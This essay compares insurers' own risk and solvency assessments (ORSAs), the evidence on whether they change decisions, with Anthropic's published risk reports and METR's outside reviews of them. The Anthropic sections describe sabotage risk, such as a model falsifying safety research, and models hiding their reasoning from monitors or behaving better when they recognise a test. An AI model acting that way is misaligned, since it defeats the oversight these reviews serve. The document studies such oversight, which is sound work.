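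The best solution is probably to standardise the facts and let insurers explain their judgements in their own words. Every insurer could fill in the same short table, showing the capital charge for each main risk, the loss in each stress test and the solvency ratio afterwards. It would then explain why it chose those scenarios, what worries it most and what it intends to do. The supervisor could also set one or two scenarios for everybody, as the IAIS suggests, provided insurers still have to design their own. It should ask for each insurer's own list of risks before sending out the common scenarios, because otherwise insurers will tend to repeat those scenarios in their lists.

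A supervisor may also want to name risks that some insurers might overlook. California finalised rules in November 2026 that require insurers to assess how climate change, artificial intelligence and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Such a list ensures that assessments cover the named risks, but it may lead insurers to neglect others, as Insurance Europe feared EIOPA's pandemic guidance would.

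The case for templates may weaken if free-form reports become easier to read. The IAIS suggests that supervisors use AI tools to compare the text of reports, and these tools could find missing subjects or contradictions in hundreds of pages. But insurers can use similar tools to write fluent reports that cover every expected subject, so a well-written page will be weaker evidence that anyone at the company thought about what it says. Supervisors would then have to rely more on meetings with managers and on records of past decisions.

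## Whether better risk management leads to better outcomes for insurers

Supervisors mostly judge an ORSA by reading it. But even a good report is worth producing only if the insurer then makes better decisions. Researchers have looked for evidence of better decisions in share prices, profits, taxes and regulatory fines. Most of them study enterprise risk management (ERM), in which a firm assesses all its risks together instead of leaving each department to manage its own. American ORSA laws require large insurers to have an ERM programme.

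### What the market pays for risk management

In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) found that investors valued American insurers with an ERM programme about 20% more highly than those without one, after allowing for other differences. They measured value with Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the value of its assets.

Other researchers have reached quite different answers. *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption* (Eastman and Xu, 2015) lists the earlier studies. Lin, Wen and Yu (2012) also used Tobin's Q but found that enterprise risk management was associated with a lower firm value. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011) and Baxter and colleagues (2013) used the risk management grades that the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gives to firms. Eckles, Hoyt and Miller looked at how much share prices fluctuate.

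| Study | Sample | Years | Sign of ERM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyt and Liebenberg | 275 firms | 1998–2005 | Keyword search | Tobin's Q about 20% higher |
| Lin, Wen and Yu | 105 firms | 2000–2007 | Keyword search | Tobin's Q about 5% lower |
| McShane, Nair and Rustambekov | 82 firms | 2006–2008 | S&P grade | No gain in Tobin's Q beyond traditional risk management |
| Baxter and colleagues | 165 yearly observations | 2006–2008 | S&P grade | Better grades go with higher Tobin's Q |
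| Eckles and colleagues | 280 firms | 1992–2008 | Keyword search | Share prices fluctuate less after adoption |

The table includes two pairs of studies that used the same kind of evidence from overlapping years but reached different conclusions, so the 20% premium is not settled.

The keyword search is a crude measure. Researchers search news and company filings for phrases such as "chief risk officer", then check by hand that the phrase refers to the firm's own programme. A firm that appoints a risk officer and ignores the advice counts the same as one that follows it. This can be badly misleading. *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025) points out that AIG had disclosed a formal ERM programme before the losses that American regulators later cited as a reason for requiring ORSAs.

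S&P's analysts at least assess the quality of a programme before grading it. McShane and colleagues found no gain in value when firms went beyond good traditional risk management, where each department handles its own risks. This casts some doubt on the value of the ORSA, which is meant to consider risks together. But a study of 82 firms over three years could easily miss a modest benefit, and Baxter and colleagues did find one.

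Some parts of a risk management programme may matter more than others. In *The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management*, Grace, Leverty and colleagues (2015) found that insurers performed better if they used economic capital models, which calculate the capital a firm needs for its own risks, and if they had a dedicated risk manager. They did better still if that manager reported to the board or the chief executive. An ORSA calls for a similar capital calculation, but a firm can meet this requirement with something much simpler than a full model.

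Volatility, the usual measure of how much a share price fluctuates, is closer to what a supervisor cares about than market value is. Eckles and colleagues also found that profit per unit of risk, measured as return on assets divided by share volatility, rose after adoption. An insurer with a 2% return and 10% volatility scores 0.20. If volatility falls to 8% and the return stays the same, the score rises to 0.25. The score can therefore rise without the firm earning more, but a rise does suggest that the firm reduced its risk without giving up a proportional share of its profit.

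### Well-run firms adopt first

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to have an ERM programme. If better-run firms are more likely to choose one, firms with a programme will tend to do better than firms without one, even if the programme has no effect.

Suppose that half of 100 insurers are well run, with a Tobin's Q of 1.2, and half are badly run, with a Q of 1.0. Forty of the well-run firms and ten of the badly run ones adopt ERM, which has no effect on any firm's Q. The adopters' average Q is then 1.16 and the others' is 1.04, so adopters appear to have a premium of about 12%.

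In a draft of *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2010) found that insurers with ERM programmes were larger than other insurers, had more institutional investors among their owners, borrowed less and bought less reinsurance. Any of these differences could go with a higher company value for reasons unrelated to risk management.

Researchers can adjust for the differences they observe between insurers, but management quality, probably the most important difference, is much harder to observe. To address this, Hoyt and Liebenberg estimated two equations together, one for which firms adopt ERM and another for what firms are worth. The method corrects the estimated premium in firm value if the factors left out of the first equation are related to those left out of the second. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt 2008), an early version of this work, used such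 a model and put the premium at about 17%. The correction is reliable only if its assumptions about the unmeasured factors hold.

Comparing each firm with its own past, before it adopted ERM, controls for differences between firms that stay constant over time, but not for other changes a firm makes when it adopts ERM. A new chief executive who appoints a risk officer may also sell a bad subsidiary and replace the head of underwriting in the same year. The estimated effect of ERM will then include the effects of all three changes.

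### What a share price reaction can show

An event study avoids some of these problems by looking at a few days instead of several years. Researchers estimate how a firm's shares would have moved on an ordinary day and treat the rest of the movement as the market's response to the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. Eastman and Xu estimated both from trading between 255 and 46 days before the event. They left out the weeks just before the event because rumours might already have affected the price.

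Suppose a share has an α of 0.01% and a β of 0.8, and the market rises 1% on the day the insurer announces an ERM programme. The expected return is 0.81%. If the share rises 2%, the abnormal return is 1.19%. Researchers add up each firm's abnormal returns over several days, average the totals across firms, and test whether the average is larger than chance would produce.

Eastman and Xu measured how stock returns responded when 43 American insurers, whose adoption dates they could establish, adopted enterprise risk management (ERM). They found no abnormal return over the whole period. The market reacted negatively or not at all to firms that adopted ERM up to 2005, but positively to later adopters. The published version of the paper, *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption, incorporation by rating agencies* (Eastman and Xu, 2021), reports the same change around 2005.

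In October 2005, S&P announced that it would grade insurers' risk management separately. Eastman and Xu think investors then understood enterprise risk management (ERM) better and that adopters could learn from earlier firms' mistakes. Another explanation is that investors expected an ERM programme to earn an insurer a better rating, which can help it win customers even if the programme doesn't reduce its risks. More firms adopted ERM in 2006 than in any other year, so some may have adopted it to improve their rating.

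Investors seemed to respond to the S&P announcement. Insurers that already had ERM had an abnormal return of 2.16% over the eleven days around it, and those without ERM showed no reaction. But Eastman and Xu ran more than twenty tests, on five groups of insurers over several overlapping windows, and about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. They also found no reaction in any group when A.M. Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, made a similar announcement four months later.

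They also examined the dates on which regulators moved towards the model ORSA law of September 2012. On some early dates, shares fell for insurers both with and without ERM. After November 2011, when a group of regulators first adopted the guidance manual, shares in insurers with ERM generally rose on the key dates and shares in the others fell.

Share prices fell for insurers without ERM and rose for those with it, but this does not show that investors expected the ORSA to make insurers safer. The same pattern would appear if investors thought the ORSA a pure waste of money, because insurers without ERM faced a new cost, while those with ERM had already paid most of it and now saw their competitors have to pay it too. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require an outcome other than the share price.

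A further difficulty is that the dates are the same for every insurer. If interest rates moved on one of them, all the shares would react together, and 50 insurers would provide little more evidence than one. Eastman and Xu's significance tests allowed for this correlation, but they couldn't remove the effect of other news. Insurers with ERM were generally larger, so they may have reacted to that news differently.

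A share price also reflects what owners expect to receive. Owners of a failing insurer can lose no more than their investment, while policyholders may go unpaid, so owners can benefit from a gamble that harms policyholders. Even a clear positive share-price reaction would therefore be weak evidence that policyholders were better protected.

### When the state chooses the date

ORSA laws offer a better test because an insurer does not decide when its state passes one. Six states adopted the law in 2013, 13 in 2014, 15 in 2015, five in 2016 and ten in 2017. Researchers can compare large insurers in states that adopted the law early with large insurers in states that adopted it later, and with small insurers that were exempt.

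Hills and colleagues used this timing to study 139 publicly traded insurers from 2007 to 2019. They found that the volatility of monthly share returns fell by one percentage point after the law came in. For example, if an insurer's monthly returns had typically strayed 8 percentage points from their average, they would now stray 7. This finding agrees with what Eckles and colleagues found for firms that adopted ERM voluntarily, and it is better evidence because it avoids the most obvious form of the selection problem.

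The fall in monthly share-price volatility does not establish that insurers became less likely to fail. Monthly volatility mostly reflects ordinary ups and downs, and an insurer can have a stable share price for years while it builds up exposure to one enormous earthquake. The fall also centred on the year the state passed the law, which is early for a whole company to have changed how it handles risk. Insurers may have prepared in advance, because the model law had been public since 2012.

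In *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness?*, Krupa (2024) used the same laws to study how aggressive insurers' tax positions were. An aggressive position saves money but carries risks that a tax department can't easily assess alone, such as damage to the firm's reputation. Insurers became significantly less aggressive after ORSA was made compulsory. Krupa's explanation is that managers had underestimated these risks until the assessment brought the information together. Knowledge from one part of the firm then changed a decision in another, much as an ORSA intends.

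### More fines after the ORSA

Hills and colleagues then looked at whether insurers broke the rules that protect their customers, and found less encouraging results. They counted fines from state insurance regulators for offences such as miscalculating claims, overcharging for cover or misleading customers about a policy.

| Share of firm-years with at least one violation | Before ORSA | After ORSA | Change |
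|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers covered by the law | 31.2% | 43.4% | +12.2 points |
| Small, exempt insurers | 2.8% | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

The simplest estimate of the law's effect is the difference between the two changes, 12.2 − (−0.8), or 13 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. Hills and colleagues' main estimate is about 6 points. It also uses the law's different dates across states and adjusts for permanent differences between firms, year-to-year changes common to all firms, and characteristics such as size and profitability.

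The increase occurred among insurers that had violations before the law, whose chance of a violation in a given year rose by about 10 percentage points. Insurers with a clean record showed no change. The increase was also concentrated in more complex firms, as measured by the length of their annual reports to investors. Managers at these firms probably had the most to learn from an assessment of the whole company.

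Hills and colleagues think managers learned that breaking these rules was cheaper than they had feared. The median fine was only $15,000, although a few cases cost far more. In 2010, New York fined UnitedHealth about $5 million and ordered it to refund $114.5 million to customers. A manager who has heard of that case but never calculated the average fine may be more cautious than the figures justify. One insurer's 2014 risk report, prepared for its ORSA and excerpted by Hills and colleagues, rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood and low in impact.

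Hills and colleagues counted fines, so their result could mean that the ORSA made regulators better at finding offences, even if insurers behaved no worse. To test this, they separated the lead state, which receives the ORSA report, from the other states where an insurer operates. The chance of a violation rose by 5.3 percentage points in the other states and by 2.7 points in the lead state, where the increase was not significantly different from zero. This is some evidence against the detection explanation, but it is limited because the two increases were not significantly different from each other and some other states can ask for a copy of the report.

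Hills and colleagues also found no increase in fines for other matters, such as workplace safety or pollution. That makes a general rise in corporate misbehaviour unlikely. But insurance regulators may still have become stricter, because different agencies enforce the other rules. For strictness to explain the whole result, regulators across the country would have had to become tougher on each insurer at around the time its lead state passed the law, which seems implausible.

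The evidence that the increase lasted is weaker. Violations rose from the second year after the law and stayed high for at least five years. But by 2017 the law covered every large insurer in the sample, leaving only small, exempt insurers for comparison. Those firms rarely had violations and may be a poor guide to what large insurers would have done without the law.

The study also leaves out mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders and so have less reason to treat them badly. Its results apply to companies with outside shareholders.

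Krupa's tax result and the violations result are consistent if the ORSA gave managers better information, as its designers intended. Managers would have cut back on aggressive tax planning because they had underestimated its risks, and mistreated customers more because they had overestimated what that would cost the firm. An ORSA measures risk to the insurer, so it counts harm to customers only as far as it might cost the firm in fines, lawsuits or lost business. If those costs are too low, a careful self-assessment will show managers that they are. The remedy is to raise the penalties, because protecting customers shouldn't depend on managers not knowing how low the penalties are.

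### Auditable records and changed decisions

The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued that risk management can turn into producing auditable records. This might happen because an auditor or supervisor can check that a committee met, that a risk register exists and that somebody signed it, but it is much harder to check whether the committee understood the risk. A firm that wants a good review will therefore put its effort into the minutes and the register. Neel and Xu raise the similar possibility that firms adopt ERM only for show, and add that managers might use the appearance of control to direct money towards their own projects.

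AIG before 2008 fits this argument well, and so do many of the weak reports that supervisors in Ireland and elsewhere have described. Grace and colleagues found that better performance was associated with a working model and a manager with access to the top of the firm. Neither of these is a document, so the findings are at least compatible with the argument.

The studies of ORSA laws are evidence against the strongest version of this view, that insurers merely wrote reports. If that were true, their taxes, share price volatility and treatment of customers should not have changed when the laws took effect. The increase in violations is especially strong evidence, because no insurer would break more rules to impress a regulator. At some firms, the assessments seem to have influenced decisions, though supervisors would not have liked all of them.

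These are average effects, however, so researchers could find a significant change overall even if only a third of insurers took the ORSA seriously. They also studied listed companies, mostly large ones, which have risk departments and answer to outside investors. Power's argument may well be right for a small captive whose manager writes twenty ORSAs from one template.

American regulators could compare their own reviews of the reports with later changes in each insurer's risk to see whether the insurers with the best reports changed most. Outside researchers can't make this comparison because the reports are confidential.

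### The missing evidence on failures

The ORSA exists mainly to stop insurers from running out of money, but none of these studies measures its effect on insurer failures. No published study appears to isolate that effect.

One reason is that insurers seldom fail. Suppose 300 insurers each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year. Over four years, about the time it took most American states to adopt the law, six would fail. Suppose also that the law covered insurers for half of that time on average and made no difference. Two or fewer of the six failures would still fall in the covered half by chance about a third of the time (22 cases in 64). A researcher who saw two failures with the ORSA and four without it could not tell whether the law had halved the failure rate or done nothing.

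Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because once every state has the law, no large insurers remain outside it for comparison. Comparing countries provides more failures to study, but countries also differ in their capital rules, accounting and economies, and the European Union introduced the ORSA together with an entirely new set of capital requirements.

Case studies of failures also support the idea that better risk management helps insurers. Most of the failures McDonnell studied began with poor management, and an honest assessment of the firm's own risks might have stopped several of them if the board had been willing to act on it. But the managers causing the trouble would often have written the assessment themselves.

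Near misses would be a better outcome to study than failures, because they are more common. A supervisor already knows which insurers have fallen below their own capital targets, cut their dividends under pressure or needed an emergency plan. If it also scored every ORSA each year, it could check after five years whether insurers with low scores had got into trouble more often than insurers with high scores and similar capital. This would show whether the reports help a supervisor tell which firms to worry about. It would not prove that writing a better ORSA prevents trouble, since good managers would probably produce both the better report and the safer firm.

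## Anthropic: risk reports and their outside reviews

Outsiders can read supervisors' criticism of ORSAs but not the reports themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its risk reports, and since October 2025 the evaluator METR has published reviews of them. Readers can therefore check, at least in part, the company's claims, METR's critique of them and what happened next.

### What the policy requires

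Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. In the current version, 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the industry.

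The same rewrite also required risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the work, concedes that Anthropic had let people believe it would pause even if other developers did not, and argues that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety efforts. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

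Anthropic's staff draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board normally hears of their decision afterwards. It must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose similar risks anyway. EIOPA, by contrast, wants an insurer's board involved from the start.

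Under this policy, Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to require reviews and to veto the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). All other reviews are voluntary, and no public authority can order one under the policy.

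The weak point is that Anthropic itself decides whether its models have reached the threshold for a mandatory review. If it concludes that they haven't, only the Trust can require one.

The terms of a compulsory review are fairly good. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Between them they see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, and they comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. But they receive the report after the executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

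### Defining the research threshold

Much of the later dispute concerns the threshold for automated AI research. A lab's models would cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI "dramatically" accelerated progress. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

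Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a lab ordinarily triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Version 3.0 left unclear whether AI would meet the definition by doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it would not, because capabilities themselves have to improve twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the two readings differ greatly. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

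Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of improvement in methods = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

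With the same computing power, researchers would have to be four times as productive to double this speed and nine times as productive to triple it. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find. These assumptions are rough, but a threshold based on productivity would clearly have been reached much earlier than the one Anthropic chose.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI helps a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing because other sources of progress are weakening. This exclusion makes sense, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. But it took effect only a week before 15 July, and the August risk report assessed Anthropic's models as of that date.

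### The first reviews: sabotage

Anthropic produced its first report of this kind in 2025, before it had to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement, describes the report as practice for possible future obligations. The report dealt with sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could falsify the results. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

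METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it, written answers and interviews. METR agreed that the risk was low and considered the redactions justified. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning towards harmful aims almost by instinct, in a way the report's tests wouldn't make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, and its confidence fell only slightly. METR also criticised the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because this left open whether the model could hide its reasoning about simple matters, such as whether it was being tested. Anthropic might therefore be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch bad behaviour.

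Both the report and the review were revised several times as the two organisations exchanged comments. This probably improved both documents, but it made METR partly an editor of the text it was judging. In 2026 METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and advised readers to consult the first. Publishing both reviews serves much the same purpose as the tracked changes the IAIS suggests for ORSAs.

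The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about such risks only for models that had crossed an earlier research threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It wrote the report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

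For its March review, METR again had access to an unredacted report and other private material, and it also used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It was most concerned about the alignment assessment, which tests whether a model has harmful aims or habits. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

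METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. We can also learn little about rare events from a few weeks without a major incident, just as an insurer can learn little about its worst possible loss from a year without a hurricane.

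Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR expected similar changes to the public version. The overall rating stayed the same. The model was already on the market, so the review could improve the argument for releasing it but not affect the decision.

### Where the argument on automated research failed

METR's review of May 2026 was much more critical. It examined a part of the February risk report that argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spent about 45 pages on sabotage but only five on this subject. The argument runs roughly as follows:

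1. AI that can do research by itself might speed up a technical field so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals, it might cause a catastrophe itself.
2. The danger arises when a model can fully automate the work that research in an important field requires.
3. Opus 4.6 handles long software tasks well but is far from full automation. Anthropic based this on internal tests of research ability, on monitoring for signs of faster progress and on a survey of how its staff used the model.
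4. Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's most capable model, so the others are no more dangerous.
5. The risk from all of them is therefore very low.

METR objected to the second step because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A model that doubles a laboratory's pace halves the time everyone else has to prepare for what the laboratory produces, even if the model replaces no scientists.

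The third step had more problems. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions offered too few gradations and their wording could influence the answers. For example, if one in seven of all staff believed that the model could do a researcher's job, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 employees in a sample would say it couldn't. A larger survey would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't correct a misconception that many employees shared, and METR's earlier research had found that people are poor at judging such matters.

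Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as negative. The mistake would hardly matter in a large survey, but in a small one the missing answer might have been the only dissent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, so the public could not have found such an error.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It still agreed with the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

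The rating was therefore probably right, but this offers limited reassurance. Anthropic would need the same kind of argument for its next model before anyone had months of experience with it, and a method that rates a weak model correctly can give the same rating to a dangerous one.

METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public text. It recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, and other evidence that would show acceleration earlier.

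### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment, the risk from models acting against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. These admissions count in the report's favour, because firms that fear punishment tend to leave such things out.

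Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) without an outside review. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the policy didn't require one because Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the research threshold, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic conceded several objections in the report without changing its conclusions. The report does include Claude's review of the misalignment section, which may have caught some mistakes, but Claude can hardly be an independent judge of its own safety.

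METR's reviews of two sections of the report came 67 and 83 days after its publication. The report now considered AI accelerating research without fully automating it, which METR had found missing in May. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but the threshold's new wording would have required it anyway.

METR saw both the public version of the report and a private one, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly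 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. In Anthropic's own example, a rate of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. If the estimate of 1.97 had a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true rate was above 2 would be about 46%. Allowing for Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat, but readers who saw only "not yet" would probably have assumed it was much lower.

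METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. The understatement still mattered because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a mandatory outside review.

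### Eleven weeks inside the company

By then METR was working under new terms. Its three projects on Anthropic's models that autumn differed in what METR could see and in what control Anthropic had over the text. In September METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had carried out before the model's release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October. A larger study of research acceleration came out on 5 November, together with the review of the August report's research section.

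| METR's work | Evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review | The internal version of the August report | Could veto publication or redact any part; made no redactions |
| Study of research acceleration | Over eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews, extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had and whether its findings depended on it |

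The formal terms of a review matter even when the company does not use its powers. During Anthropic's checks of the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues edited mainly the wording and changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports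 that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their findings.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results of the November study. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

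The published evidence rests mainly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

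METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. An 80% share would easily meet the policy's requirement that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. But METR considered this guess very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

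### What readers could not see

The published figures alone are not enough to tell whether progress had doubled. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

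This reason is serious because if a risk report shows how a lab sped up its research, competitors can copy the method and bring the danger closer. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. An insurer seldom faces this conflict, because publishing its flood exposure doesn't make floods more likely.

The ban on vetoes left METR free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it gave much less protection to the evidence behind them. METR did what it could to make up for this. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore know that METR's conclusion is a judgement and roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check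 the conclusion themselves.

METR's trustworthiness is therefore important. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms. But METR had said bluntly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and the company gave it far more access three months later, so Anthropic did not punish the criticism, at least in this case.

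In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the study, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. That would be closer to insurance, where a public authority reads the confidential report.

Since July, Anthropic has had to share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Those staff still get a version with minimal redactions. The policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people can object.

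### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra reports that in a securities filing in early November, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

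The policy allows this, since it covers acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. Acting on expectations is also more cautious than waiting for proof. But the wording let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding that its July models might have crossed it, and so without conceding that the August report had been wrong.

The change came five days after METR published its findings, which Anthropic had seen earlier because it had to check them for redactions. METR probably had some influence, but the company had already warned investors that it was close, and it also had newer data than in August. It had another reason to be frank, because securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such a filing. We can't tell how much each of these contributed.

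Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. Its policy links the threshold to several plans, including ambitious security research, full records of critical AI development, systematic tests for hidden goals and external review of risk reports. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.

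The basis for the November decision may also create a loophole. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable, so the compulsory review still would not apply. Anthropic could settle this by stating which models, if any, it now considers highly capable.

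### Did the reviews change anything?

The reviews most clearly affected the text of the reports. Anthropic revised the pilot report during METR's review and supplied a new version of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR expected corrections to the section on automated research. None of the three reviews changed a risk rating, but METR agreed with the ratings, so Anthropic had little reason to change them. The November review is the most likely to have changed a conclusion, although Anthropic reached its new position on different grounds.

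There is much less evidence that the reviews changed Anthropic's conduct. The first three reviews came after Anthropic had released the models in question. Before METR reviewed the August report, Anthropic had also decided not to release a stronger internal model, Model 2. No published evidence shows that a review delayed a release, stopped a training run or led to a particular new safeguard. Such effects could exist without being public, since companies rarely say what they would otherwise have done.

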